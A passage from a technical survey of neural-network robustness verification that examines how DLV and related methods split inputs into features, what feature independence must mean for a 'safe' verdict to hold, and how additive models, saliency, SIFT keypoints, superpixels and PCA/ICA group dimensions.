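| 20 | 2 | 1,048,576 | 2,048 |
| 30 | 3 | 1,073,741,824 | 3,072 |
| 100 | 10 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | 10,240 |

Each additional group of 10 dimensions multiplies the number of checks in the full search by 1,024 but adds only 1,024 checks to the search by features. The same 30 dimensions need 65,536 checks when split into two groups of 15, and 192 when split into six groups of five. If the groups are uneven, the largest one accounts for most of the checks.

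For image networks, Huang and colleagues used features of five dimensions. Each dimension can go down one step, stay or go up one step, so a slice has $3^5 = 243$ points. The 150 free dimensions above would form 30 features with 7,290 points in total, instead of $3.7 \times 10^{71}$.

The case for searching so few points rests on the theory that natural images occupy a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel combinations. In this theory, individual features, such as the red frame of a street sign, form lower-dimensional surfaces within the manifold, and a classifier has to separate these tangled surfaces. Huang and colleagues reduce the number of points by "assuming that the appearance of features is independent", which they take to mean that DLV can change the features one by one in any order.

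### Fixed order or every order

DLV's single-path search changes the features in a fixed order, starting with the most prominent, while its multi-path search explores different orders.

The simplest case has two features of one dimension each. The original activation is (0, 0), and the chosen change raises each feature's value to 1. If DLV changes the first feature and then the second, it visits (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). In the opposite order, it visits (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each path misses one of the four combinations, but together they cover all four.

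A multi-path search loses much of the saving. Three features can be changed in six orders, which pass through eight combinations of changed and unchanged features. From each combination, DLV can search the slice of any feature that it hasn't changed yet. This gives 12 slices instead of three, provided that the chosen change to each feature is the same in every order. With ten two-valued dimensions per feature, the number of checks rises from 3,072 to 12,288. For $m$ features, the number of slices is $m \cdot 2^{m-1}$, or about 16 billion for 30 features. Huang and colleagues describe the verification process as exponential in the number of features, and its complexity as prohibitive for larger images.

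They found that a single path is often enough to find an adversarial example, but that several paths may lead to one closer to the original image. For multi-path search, DLV uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples sequences of choices and gradually concentrates on the promising ones. This method is guaranteed to converge only with infinite sampling, so a time-limited run may leave some orders untried.

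## What independence between features has to mean

Huang and colleagues justify searching one slice per feature by assuming that the features are independent. "Independent" can mean at least five things here. Several of these meanings hold for almost any division of an image into blocks, but they don't rule out a misclassification that appears only when two features change together.

### Five meanings of the word

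Two features are independent in the weakest sense if they share no dimensions, which we can check by comparing their lists of pixels. A change to one feature then doesn't overwrite the other. DLV's definition of a partition already requires this kind of independence.

Independence can also mean that the order of the changes doesn't matter. This is true if the groups are disjoint and the search chooses the new values in advance. The order can matter if a change depends on the rest of the image. For example, if one change darkens a block to match its neighbour and another brightens the neighbour, the result depends on which comes first. When the order doesn't matter, one order is enough to reach the final input, but different orders pass through different intermediate inputs.

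Features are independent in the input region if every combination of their permitted values is allowed. The region is then a product of smaller regions, which can be checked from its definition. A box is a product, but a Euclidean ball is not, nor is a region that limits how many pixels can change. In a product region, a verifier can choose the worst value of each feature without restricting the others. For the same reason, a proof has to cover every combination of permitted changes.

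Statistical independence is a property of the data. The value of one feature carries no information about the others, so the probability of a combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Researchers can only test for this on samples, which can reveal dependence but can't prove that there is none. Statistical independence lets researchers calculate how often a combination occurs, but local robustness requires the right answer on every input in the region, including combinations that almost never occur.

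Finally, the features may not interact in the network's output. The margin is then additive:

$$m(x) = m_0 + g_1(x_{G_1}) + \dots + g_k(x_{G_k}),$$

where $x_{G_i}$ stands for the values of the dimensions in feature $G_i$. For two features $a$ and $b$, this means that changing $a$ has the same effect on the margin whatever the value of $b$. In particular,

$$m(1,1) - m(1,0) - m(0,1) + m(0,0) = 0.$$

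Four runs of the network can therefore disprove additivity. Proving it on a continuous region requires an argument from the network's structure or an analysis of the whole region, because no finite number of runs is enough. For example, if bound propagation shows that each ReLU stays either active or inactive throughout the region, the scores are linear there and therefore additive for any grouping of the dimensions.

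With more than two classes, features can interact in the margin even when every class score is additive. Suppose the correct class leads one rival by $1 - a$ and another by $1 - b$. The margin is the smaller of the two leads. When $a = 1$, the margin is already 0, and raising $b$ to 1 doesn't lower it further. A verifier can avoid this by treating each rival class separately.

### Safe alone, unsafe together

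If the margin is additive and the region is a product, separate checks can give the exact answer, provided that they return numbers. Let $D_i$ be the worst drop for feature $G_i$, meaning the margin at the original input $x_0$ minus the lowest margin on that feature's slice through $x_0$. Each term of the sum depends on one feature only, and the region allows all the features to take their worst values at once. Therefore

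$$\min_{x \in R} m(x) = m(x_0) - (D_1 + \dots + D_k).$$

Two examples show what happens with and without interaction. In both, $a$ and $b$ are one-dimensional features that range from 0 to 1. The starting point is $a = b = 0$, where the margin is 1.

| Margin | Lowest when only $a$ varies | Lowest when only $b$ varies | Lowest when both vary | Margin of 1 minus both drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 - 0.6a - 0.6b$ | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
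| $1 - 1.5ab$ | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The two features share no dimensions, the order of the changes doesn't affect the final input, and the region is a square, which is a product. Both slices are safe in both examples, but the input (1, 1) is misclassified.

The margin $1 - 0.6a - 0.6b$ has no interaction between $a$ and $b$. Each feature alone lowers it by 0.6, so together they lower it by 1.2, more than the 1 available. A verifier that adds the two drops finds the error, but one that keeps only the two "safe" verdicts loses the information that each feature used up more than half the margin.

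With the margin $1 - 1.5ab$, changing either feature alone lowers the margin by 0, so the sum of the drops wrongly predicts a margin of 1 when both change. One ReLU is enough to produce this pattern. The margin $1 - 1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ has the same values at all four corners, because the neuron is active only when $a + b$ exceeds 1.

Statistical independence doesn't prevent misclassification in either example. If $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the network misclassifies about 5.6% of inputs in the additive example and 6.3% in the other. Conversely, features that always occur together in the data can still have additive effects on the margin.

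### What a sequential search adds

Because DLV moves to a chosen activation before it varies the next feature, it also reaches some inputs in which both features have changed.

In the additive example, suppose the search moves to $a = 1$ before varying $b$. The margin on the new slice is $0.4 - 0.6b$, which falls to −0.2 at $b = 1$, so the search finds the error. If the search stops at $a = 0.5$, the margin is $0.7 - 0.6b$, which never falls below 0.1, so the search misses the error. The search succeeds only if it moves $a$ to at least $2/3$.

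If the margin is additive and the region is a product, a search that always moves to the lowest margin on the current slice would reach the overall minimum. But DLV checks only whether the class changes. Along the first slice, $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1$ both give the correct class, so this check gives no reason to prefer either.

With interaction, even moving to the lowest margin can fail. Take the margin

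$$1 + 0.2a + 0.2b - 1.5ab.$$

Raising either feature alone increases the margin, so whichever feature the search tries first, it stays at (0, 0) and never reaches (1, 1), where the margin is −0.1.

### When separate verdicts are enough

Verdicts alone are enough if the set of correctly classified inputs in the region is itself a product over the features. Let $R_i$ be the set of values that the region permits for feature $G_i$. The condition is that there are sets $A_i \subseteq R_i$ such that

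$$\{x \in R : m(x) > 0\} = A_1 \times \dots \times A_k.$$

Each feature has its own set of acceptable values, and an input is safe exactly when every feature has an acceptable value. If the network classifies $x_0$ correctly, all of its features have acceptable values. If a slice through $x_0$ is safe, every permitted value of the feature that varies along it is acceptable. If every slice is safe, $A_i = R_i$ for every feature, so the whole region is safe.

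The additive example violates this condition. Its safe set is the square without the corner where $a + b \ge 5/3$. The value $a = 1$ is acceptable when $b = 0$ but not when $b = 1$, so there is no single list of acceptable values for $a$.

The condition does not require an additive margin either. Suppose the margin is the smaller of $1 - 0.6a$ and $1 - 0.6b$. This makes the features interact, but the whole square is still safe, with a lowest margin of 0.4. The two verdicts give the right answer, while subtracting both drops from 1 gives −0.2 and fails to prove the square safe.

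Checking the slices can't establish that the safe set is a product. If all the slices are safe, the safe set is a product only if the entire region is safe, which is what the verifier is meant to prove. The condition has to be justified another way, such as by a decision rule that tests each feature separately and accepts an input only if every test succeeds.

### The premises of DLV's guarantee

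Huang and colleagues state that DLV finds a misclassification in the region if one exists. Their three theorems are about the full search and depend on coverage and minimal steps. They later introduce features to reduce the search to a feasible size, but they give no theorem for this reduction.

DLV can ensure coverage in automatic mode because each selected dimension ranges over a whole number of steps on either side of its original value, so the boxes of the steps fill the region exactly. When DLV searches by features, its steps cover each slice but miss most combinations of changes to different features.

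Huang and colleagues can't confirm that the steps are minimal, so they argue from the fact that pixels take whole-number values. This doesn't show that the steps were minimal in their search of MNIST images, which began in the first hidden layer and changed selected activations there by 1 at each step. Stored images can produce only finitely many activations in that layer, but these need not lie on DLV's grid.

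DLV assumes that features are independent instead of checking the combinations missing from the slices. This assumption can fail even when every step in the slices is minimal. In the additive example with steps of 0.5, the search can move to $a = 0.5$ before varying $b$. The margins are then 1, 0.7 and 0.4 on the first slice, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on the second. The network classifies every input between these points correctly, so each step is minimal. Both of DLV's feature checks succeed, but (1, 1) is misclassified.

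The case for independence comes from the manifold theory in the previous section. That theory supports searching a few dimensions at a time, because it suggests that a few numbers can describe each feature. But it doesn't imply that the margin is additive or that the safe set is a product, because a classifier that has to separate tangled surfaces may well respond to particular combinations of features. The region around an image also contains many unnatural images, which the theory doesn't describe.

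Huang and colleagues assume that the *appearance* of features is independent. This reads most naturally as a claim about which features occur together in images, but they draw a conclusion from it about the order of the changes. Reducing the problem to separate slices requires the stronger property that safe values remain safe in combination.

These gaps affect only DLV's "safe" verdicts. If the search finds a misclassified input in the region, the error is real whether or not the features are independent.

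### Why surveys disagree about DLV

Later surveys disagree on whether DLV is sound and complete, partly because the terms are used differently. Huang and colleagues call their analysis sound, and complete if the steps are minimal. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* reverses the terms, calling the original DLV always complete, and sound only when the search tree is minimal. In both accounts, the "safe" verdict depends on minimal steps. The survey classifies its own reimplementation of DLV as sound but incomplete.

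*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* calls DLV both sound and complete, but it assumes discrete images and a set of minimal manipulations. Huang and colleagues say they cannot confirm that premise in practice.

Meng and colleagues warn that discretisation can miss violations unless the chosen points capture all the key parts of the network's output, and they call a guarantee of soundness "challenging". They also find no guarantee of completeness, by which they mean that the verifier never raises a false alarm. Searching hidden layers could cause false alarms, since an altered activation may correspond only to images outside the original region.

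These assessments depend on the size of the steps, and none makes soundness depend on independence between features. The conditional reading is right for the full search, where "safe" is reliable if the steps cover the region and are minimal. Those two conditions are not enough for the search by features, as the example with steps of 0.5 shows. Without a separate argument that safe values remain safe in combination, that version of DLV can find errors, but its "safe" verdict is not a proof.

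### Networks that are additive by construction

Some networks can't have interactions between their inputs. Agarwal and colleagues introduced neural additive models in 2021, mainly to make predictions easier to interpret. Each input has its own small network $f_i$, and the model adds their outputs to a constant $\beta_0$:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n).$$

With two classes, the model predicts one class if the sum is at least zero and the other if it is negative. With more classes, each class's score is its own sum, so the difference between any two scores is also additive.

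If the original prediction is positive and the region is a box with $x_i$ between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the lowest score is

$$\min_{x \in R} f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{l_i \le x_i \le u_i} f_i(x_i).$$

A problem with $n$ free dimensions becomes $n$ problems with one free dimension each. With 30 inputs, cutting each interval into 100 pieces takes 3,000 checks, whereas cutting the whole box the same way would produce $10^{60}$ smaller boxes. Adding guaranteed lower limits for the one-dimensional problems gives a valid lower limit for the model, so exact minima aren't necessary. If that limit is at least zero, the prediction cannot change.

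*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses this structure to find sufficient explanations. A set of inputs is a sufficient explanation if fixing them at their original values keeps the prediction the same however the other inputs vary within the region. Certifying one means proving robustness while all the other inputs vary, so a smaller explanation requires a proof over more free dimensions.

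The method first estimates how far each input can lower the score. It starts with an interval that contains the minimum of $f_i$ and uses a verifier to check whether $f_i$ always stays above the midpoint. The result shows which half contains the minimum, and the method repeats the check on that half until it can rank the inputs by their largest drops. It can process all the inputs in parallel.

The method then frees the inputs with the smallest drops and keeps the others fixed. For example, suppose the score is 1 and the four inputs have worst drops of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three can vary together because their drops add up to 0.9, which is less than the score, so fixing the fourth is enough. A greedy method that freed the fourth input first would have only 0.1 of the score left and would have to fix the other three. None of those three could be removed from its explanation, but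 the explanation would be three times as large as necessary.

Bassan and colleagues prove that their ranking always yields an explanation of the smallest possible size. They prove this by showing that if a fixed input has a smaller drop than a free one, swapping them keeps the prediction safe. The ranking also allows a binary search for the cut-off, so the number of queries to the full model grows logarithmically with the number of inputs. For general networks, known methods need exponentially many queries in the worst case to find a smallest explanation. If two drops are almost equal, ranking them takes longer, but for ReLU models the total number of queries still grows at most linearly with the size of the model's description.

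The table compares the average explanation size and time with those of two greedy methods, which remove inputs one at a time and check the full model after each removal.

| Data set | Ranking by worst drop | Greedy, fixed order | Greedy, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 inputs, 36 s | 16.58 inputs, 635 s | 16.27 inputs, 637 s |
| CREDIT | 3.76 inputs, 133 s | 12.42 inputs, 474 s | 3.82 inputs, 408 s |
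| FICO HELOC | 5.59 inputs, 318 s | 15.60 inputs, 146 s | 9.45 inputs, 250 s |

The explanations are smaller on all three data sets, though on FICO HELOC, which contains credit applications, the method is slower than both alternatives.

Bassan and colleagues also replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the time to 5 to 7 seconds, but α,β-CROWN confirmed only 31.37% of the resulting explanations on CREDIT and 25.49% on FICO HELOC. Each function in these models has only one input, so the features don't interact. Checking a grid of points can therefore give wrong results even when the features are independent in the strongest sense.

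### Allowing some inputs to interact

Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, extend this approach to models whose terms may depend on several inputs:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_{T} f_T(x_T).$$

Here each $T$ is a set of inputs that may interact, and one input can belong to several sets. The order of the model is the size of its largest set, so a model whose largest sets are pairs has order 2.

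Refaeli and colleagues prove that once the order reaches some fixed constant, finding a smallest sufficient explanation is as hard as it is for a general network. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, the search then needs exponentially many verification queries in the worst case. Checking whether a given set of inputs is sufficient still takes a single query.

Shared inputs cause the difficulty, because the worst value for one term may be the best for another. Refaeli and colleagues give an example with three inputs, in which the first and third are fixed and the second can be 0 or 1. One term contributes −2 if the second input is 0 and 3 if it is 1. The other contributes 3 if it is 0 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 in both cases, so the prediction is safe. Minimising the terms separately gives −2 for each and a total of −4, because it lets the second input be 0 in one term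 and 1 in the other.

Minimising the terms separately can therefore reject a safe explanation, but it never accepts an unsafe one. Summing the drops on separate slices missed the error in $1 - 1.5ab$. A term that contains both $a$ and $b$ lets them vary together, so its worst drop is 1.5 and the predicted margin is the correct −0.5. One of Refaeli and colleagues' two methods uses these sums to find the smallest explanation that remains valid with private copies, and the number of queries it needs grows linearly with the size of the model.

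Their other method removes the private copies by merging sets that overlap. If one term depends on inputs 1 and 2, another on 2 and 3, and a third on 4, the merged groups are {1, 2, 3} and {4}. The groups share no inputs and each term depends on only one group, so the model is additive over the groups. Refaeli and colleagues prove that the method then finds a smallest sufficient explanation in the ordinary sense. The exact sum also requires a product region such as a box, which is the shape they used in their main experiments.

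Merging can produce independent features, but it helps only if the groups stay small, because the method considers every subset of each group and a group of $s$ inputs has $2^s$ subsets. If every pair of inputs interacts, merging leaves a single group of all the inputs. The same would usually happen in an ordinary image network, because neurons in later layers depend on large parts of the image.

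Refaeli and colleagues tested models of order 2 on nine data sets with 8 to 30 inputs. With small merged groups, their method found smaller explanations on average than two greedy methods on all nine data sets, and was faster than both on seven. On HELOC, its explanations contained 21.1% of the inputs, compared with 55.2% and 62.3% for the greedy methods. With terms for all pairs and private copies, the method was fastest on eight data sets but found the smallest explanations on only four.

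On Breast Cancer, the explanations from merged groups contained an average of 1.6% of the 30 inputs, or about half an input, so more than half of the explanations must have been empty. An empty explanation means that the prediction holds throughout the box with all 30 inputs free.

Explanations took much longer to compute as interactions grew larger. On Bike Sharing, which has 12 inputs, Refaeli and colleagues trained models of order 2, 3 and 4 with merged groups of up to four, five and six inputs. The average time per explanation rose from 243 seconds at order 2 to 914 seconds at order 3. At order 4, the method produced a usable explanation within an hour for only 31.8% of the examples.

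### What additivity costs in accuracy

Forbidding interactions can make a model less accurate. The table shows test accuracy and average explanation time for three kinds of additive model that Refaeli and colleagues trained.

| Data set | One input per term | Pairs, small merged groups | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 86.19%, 6 s | 87.77%, 50 s | 88.86%, 72 s |
| COMPAS | 66.48%, 4 s | 67.99%, 40 s | 67.42%, 26 s |
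| Heart Disease | 85.25%, 1 s | 85.25%, 183 s | 85.25%, 131 s |

Pairs also improved accuracy on Bike Sharing, and raising the order from 2 to 4 increased it further, from 91.63% to 92.95%. The improvements in the table are at most 2.67 percentage points, while explanations took 7 to 171 times as long.

Refaeli and colleagues also compared additive models with ordinary networks on two data sets. They trained an ordinary network, detected its most important interactions, and built an additive model that allowed only those. The merged groups contained three or four inputs. Accuracy fell from 75.32% to 72.73% on Diabetes and from 86.89% to 83.61% on Heart Disease. The test sets contain only 154 and 61 examples, so the additive model made four more errors on Diabetes and two more on Heart Disease.

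These are small tables of measurements and personal data, where single inputs can be informative by themselves, unlike pixels. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether two black-or-white pixels have the same colour. An additive model, which adds up a separate function of each pixel, would need a positive score for black–black and white–white, and a negative score for black–white and white–black. But the two scores that must be positive have the same sum as the two that must be negative, because both sums include each pixel's black value once and its white value once. That sum cannot be both positive and negative, so no additive model can solve the task. Detecting an edge requires the same kind of comparison between neighbouring pixels.

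## How features are found in data

A search by features needs the input dimensions to be grouped first. Researchers have grouped them using values inside the network, each pixel's effect on the output, or the image alone. Dimensions that interact should be in the same group so that separate checks can be combined into a proof, but most of these methods group dimensions by other criteria, such as importance or colour.

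### Extreme activations in a hidden layer

DLV's automatic rule starts from one image and one layer. It runs the network on the image, records the value of every neuron in the layer, and computes the average. It then keeps a preset number of neurons whose values lie furthest from that average, in either direction. If the layer has $n$ neurons with values $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the rule ranks neuron $p$ by

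$$\left|\, a_p - \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} a_q \,\right|.$$

For example, six neurons with values 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 1.1 and 2 have an average of 0.6. If the rule keeps two, it keeps the neurons at 2 and 0, which are 1.4 and 0.6 from the average, so an inactive neuron can count as extreme.

The neurons that the rule keeps become the free dimensions. The rule therefore determines both the region and which dimensions can be grouped into features, and a "safe" verdict doesn't cover changes to the neurons the rule leaves out. Huang and colleagues then give every feature the same preset number of dimensions, but they don't specify how to choose which dimensions to group together.

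When DLV moves to the next layer, it takes each free dimension and finds the neurons that receive it as an input. Of these, it keeps the one furthest from the new layer's average. If two free dimensions lead to the same neuron, the new region has fewer free dimensions than the old one.

Huang and colleagues argue that extreme values represent more explicit knowledge, so changing them is more likely to change the class. They also tried choosing dimensions by derivatives computed through several layers. A derivative measures how strongly later values respond to a very small change. They report that this method was less effective in their experiments but give no figures. This may be because DLV takes large steps, while a derivative describes only tiny changes.

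The rule uses the hidden values and the connections between layers, but not the output. It is meant to find errors quickly and does not favour independent groups. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, and the patches of neighbouring neurons overlap. One bright edge can therefore produce several extreme values at once, and fixed-size groups may separate them.

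### Ranking pixels by their effect on the output

Saliency methods measure how much each pixel matters to the network's answer. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, define the sensitivity of a set of pixels $T$ as the largest fall in the network's confidence in the original class when only those pixels vary:

$$s_T = f_c(x_0) - \min_{x \in X_T} f_c(x).$$

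The set $X_T$ contains every image that matches the original outside $T$. For single pixels, the method tries evenly spaced values of each one and records the lowest confidence. Twenty MNIST images require 15,680 of these searches. A graphics processor can evaluate all the altered images as one batch, which makes the calculation fast.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) uses these sensitivities to group pixels. Its tool, DeepGame, treats the search for the nearest misclassified image as a two-player game. The grouping method sorts the pixels by sensitivity and divides the ranking into non-overlapping groups, ten of unequal size in the paper's examples. On a CIFAR-10 photograph of a ship, the most influential groups roughly trace the ship's outline. The method needs the network's confidence values but not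 its weights.

Pixels with similar sensitivity need not interact, and pixels that interact can have very different sensitivities. Suppose four pixels $p$, $q$, $r$ and $s$ are 0 in the original image and can rise to 1, and the score of the correct class is

$$2 - 0.3p - 0.25q - 0.5pr - 0.5qs.$$

Changing one pixel at a time lowers the score by 0.3 for $p$, 0.25 for $q$, and 0 for $r$ and $s$. Splitting this ranking in half gives the groups {$p$, $q$} and {$r$, $s$}, so both interactions are between pixels in different groups. The worst drops on the two slices are 0.55 and 0, which add up to 0.55, but changing all four pixels lowers the score by 1.55.

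Grouping the pixels as {$p$, $r$} and {$q$, $s$} makes the score additive. The groups' worst drops are 0.8 and 0.75, which add up to the correct 1.55. A saliency ranking can't find these groups, because it measures each pixel while the other pixel in its group is still 0.

### Keypoints from the image alone

The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) is an older computer-vision method that finds distinctive points in an image without a neural network. It works as follows:

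1. Blur the image by several different amounts, then repeat the process on copies of the image at half the resolution, a quarter, and so on.
2. Subtract neighbouring blurred versions from each other, which leaves spots that are lighter or darker than their surroundings.
3. Mark a point if its value is higher or lower than all its neighbours, both in the same version and in the versions with slightly more or less blur.
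4. Record the point's position in the original image, its size, and its response strength, which depends on how well it persists across different amounts of blur.

The marked points are called keypoints. SIFT tends to find the same ones after someone shifts, rotates or resizes the image.

Keypoints don't cover every pixel, so *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, spreads each one over the image as a bell-shaped distribution. The distribution is centred on the keypoint, and its width equals the keypoint's size. A keypoint's weight is its share of the total response strength. If three keypoints have strengths of 5, 3 and 2, their weights are 50%, 30% and 20%. With weights $\phi_i$ and distributions $G_i$, the probability of choosing pixel $p$ is

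$$P(p) = \sum_i \phi_i \, G_i(p).$$

The study's printed formula multiplies the weighted terms, but its simulations draw a keypoint and then a pixel near it, which corresponds to adding them.

For a keypoint of size 2, a pixel two steps to the side is 61% as likely as the pixel at the centre, and a pixel six steps away is about 1% as likely. Every pixel has some probability under every keypoint, so these features overlap. DeepGame requires groups that don't overlap, so Wu and colleagues derive a partition from the keypoints. One way would be to assign each pixel to the keypoint that gives it the highest probability.

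### How well keypoints guide an attack

Wicker and colleagues used the distribution to decide which pixels an attack should try first. In each move, their tool, SafeCV, selects a keypoint, then a pixel near it, and sets that pixel to its highest or lowest value. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, as DLV's multi-path search does, to favour keypoints that led to a misclassification with few changes. SafeCV needs this correction because SIFT selects keypoints without using the network, which may respond to other parts of the image.

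The main experiment used a 12-layer MNIST network with 600,810 parameters and accuracy above 99%, and a CIFAR-10 network with 1,250,858 parameters. Wicker and colleagues attacked 1,000 random images from each data set for up to one minute each. They compared the number of changes with published results for two attacks that use the network's internals. CW, by Carlini and Wagner, treats the attack as an optimisation problem, and JSMA uses derivatives to select influential pixels. Wu and colleagues later ran all three tools on newly trained networks, with a limit of ten minutes.

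| Attack | MNIST, original study | MNIST, retest | CIFAR-10, original study | CIFAR-10, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 27.96 | 9 | 9.19 |
| CW | 8.5 | 7.07 | 5.8 | 3.52 |
| JSMA (two versions in the original study) | 17 and 20 | 33.86 | 25 and 20 | 19.61 |

The table shows the average number of changes needed for a misclassification, so lower numbers mean a better attack. On CIFAR-10, the original study counted colour values for SafeCV and JSMA but pixels for CW. Each pixel has three colour values, so CW's 5.8 pixels correspond to between 5.8 and 17.4 colour values, which makes its comparison with SafeCV inconclusive. The retest counted pixels for every tool.

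SafeCV ranked between CW and JSMA in the retest on both data sets, but on MNIST it needed about twice as many changes as in the original study. DeepGame, using saliency groups, needed to change only 6.11 pixels on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10. DeepGame also used a different search algorithm, so this doesn't show that saliency groups are better than keypoints.

Wicker and colleagues also attacked the network that won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. Each image has 37,632 dimensions, and the network's accuracy was above 90%. On 1,000 images, SafeCV changed the network's answer by altering an average of 4.85 dimensions, in about 0.3 seconds per image. It then tried to make the network report a green light on the 500 or so images not already classified as green, and succeeded on all of them, altering an average of 3.23 dimensions. In one case, changing one pixel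 made the network classify a red light as green with 95% confidence.

Larger images needed more changes. In four examples on VGG16, a network for ImageNet photographs, SafeCV made between 113 and 287 changes.

Another test addressed the claim that adversarial examples stop working when a camera moves. Wicker and colleagues printed an altered photograph of a traffic light and photographed the print from several angles and distances. The object detector YOLO still misclassified the lights, for example as ovens or microwaves. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to SIFT's tolerance of rotation and resizing. However, this tolerance only means that SIFT finds the same keypoints again, not that a network will repeat its error. The test also used very few images.

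### What the search can guarantee

The experiments test networks but don't verify them. Any misclassified image that SafeCV finds is a real error, but a search that finds nothing within a minute leaves most combinations untried. Wicker and colleagues write that they had not yet found a safe network.

Wicker and colleagues' theory describes a search with unlimited time. If the two players cooperate and the search examines every sequence of moves, it finds the nearest misclassified image on a grid with step size $\tau$. This result doesn't assume independent features, because the full search includes changes to any combination of keypoints. The features affect only how soon the search reaches a given image. Wicker and colleagues note that the method could start from random weights, though it would converge more slowly. They estimate the number of states at roughly $1000^{20}$ for MNIST and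 CIFAR-10 images and $50000^{100}$ for ImageNet images, so a complete search is infeasible.

To extend the result to images between the grid points, they require a step size of

$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{\hbar}.$$

The constant $\hbar$ limits how much the confidence can change relative to the sum of all pixel changes. The number $\ell$ is the smallest difference in confidence between any two images with different classes. But two images on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close together, with almost equal confidences. On a continuous set of images, $\ell$ is therefore zero and no positive step size satisfies the condition. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating $\ell$ from training and test images, which can give a positive number but not a valid limit.

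The proof also assumes that every image lies within a total distance of $\tau/2$ of some grid image. This is false even for two pixels. If $\tau = 1$, the centre of a grid square differs from each corner by 0.5 in both pixels, so the total distance is 1, not 0.5. Wu and colleagues repair both steps in their later theory by using a covering distance that accounts for the number of dimensions and replacing $\ell$ with the margin at each grid image.

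### Clusters of similar colour

A superpixel is a cluster of pixels that look alike. Wu and colleagues present superpixels, formed using colour and K-means clustering, as a third way to form DeepGame's groups. K-means starts with $K$ provisional centres, assigns each pixel to the nearest one, and moves each centre to the average of its pixels. It repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

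For example, suppose four pixels have grey values 0, 10, 200 and 220, and the provisional centres are at 0 and 10. At first, the pixel at 0 forms one cluster and the other three form another, with an average of about 143. The pixel at 10 is now closer to the first centre, so it moves to the first cluster. The final clusters are {0, 10} and {200, 220}. The procedure needs only the image and the number of clusters, and it assigns each pixel to exactly one cluster.

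Clustering by colour alone can join distant parts of an image, so many superpixel methods also use position. Without position, most of the black background of an MNIST digit would fall into one cluster of several hundred pixels, which would remove most of the benefit of searching by features.

Colour is also a poor guide to which pixels interact. An edge-detecting neuron compares pixels on opposite sides of an edge, which usually differ in colour. Superpixel boundaries tend to follow edges, so they often separate the pixels that the neuron compares.

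### Features as combinations of neurons

All the procedures so far sort the existing dimensions. A feature can also be a new quantity computed from many neurons. In *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation*, Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues (2021) extract such features from hidden layers and then estimate how features in successive layers depend on each other.

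For each layer, the method runs the network on a set of training images, records the hidden neurons' values before the activation function, and applies one of two standard techniques to them. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of neurons that varies most across the images, then finds further sums at right angles to the earlier ones. Independent component analysis (ICA) seeks weighted sums that are as statistically independent as possible.

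ICA is therefore the only procedure here designed to make features independent in any sense, and only in the data, so the features can still interact in the network's output. The features also aren't groups of neurons, because every neuron can contribute to every feature.

Berthier and colleagues next cut each feature's range into intervals. They can make the intervals equally wide, put equal numbers of training images in each, or place the cuts where few images fall. In some versions they add an open-ended interval at each end, for values beyond any seen in training.

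Each feature becomes a node in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which nodes stand for uncertain quantities and arrows for direct dependence. The feature's intervals are the node's possible states. Arrows run to each node from all features in the preceding analysed layer, and a table at the node gives the probability of each of its intervals for every combination of intervals in that layer. In one small example, when two features of a hidden layer are in states 1 and 0, a feature of the next layer is in state 0 with probability 0.05.

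These tables can become very large. If the preceding layer has three features with four intervals each, there are $4^3 = 64$ combinations to cover. Ten such features give $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations.

The method measures dependence between layers but assumes much of the independence within a layer. The model has no arrows between features of the same layer, so it treats first-layer features as independent and later features as independent given the preceding layer. Searching by slices requires knowing whether features of the same layer can change separately, which the model doesn't test.

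The probabilities also describe only the data. Berthier and colleagues prove that every image used to build the model has a probability above zero, so a combination with probability zero didn't occur in those images. Such a combination may still be possible within a verification region, so a verifier couldn't skip it.

Berthier and colleagues use rare intervals as targets for new tests. Starting from an existing image, they solve a linear programme, an optimisation problem built from linear formulas, to find the closest image that moves one feature into the target interval. Because the formulas only approximate the network, the feature often falls outside the interval when the network processes the new image.

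They tried the method on two small MNIST networks, each with a layer of 42 neurons before the ten outputs. For each of two coverage measures, they report 360 runs of up to 100 attempts. When the goal was to reach every interval of every feature, 10% to 60% of attempts produced a new test image. Coverage rose in jumps and often stalled. Most adversarial examples appeared within the first 30 to 40 attempts, and most came from versions with the open-ended intervals. The choice between PCA and ICA did not visibly affect the number of tests or the coverage.

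In a further experiment, they changed one feature while requiring the layer's other features to keep their original values, much as a slice does. The new images were closer to their targets overall, but they had not made noticeably more progress from the starting image. The benefit almost disappeared in the network with a max-pooling layer. These results concern test generation, and none of the runs proves a region safe.

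### Grouping by measured interaction

The sensitivities defined by Ruan and colleagues could reveal some interactions, although they use them to bound how many pixels an attack must change. Worst drops add up on a box when the score is additive over single pixels. The difference

$$s_{\{i,j\}} - s_{\{i\}} - s_{\{j\}}$$

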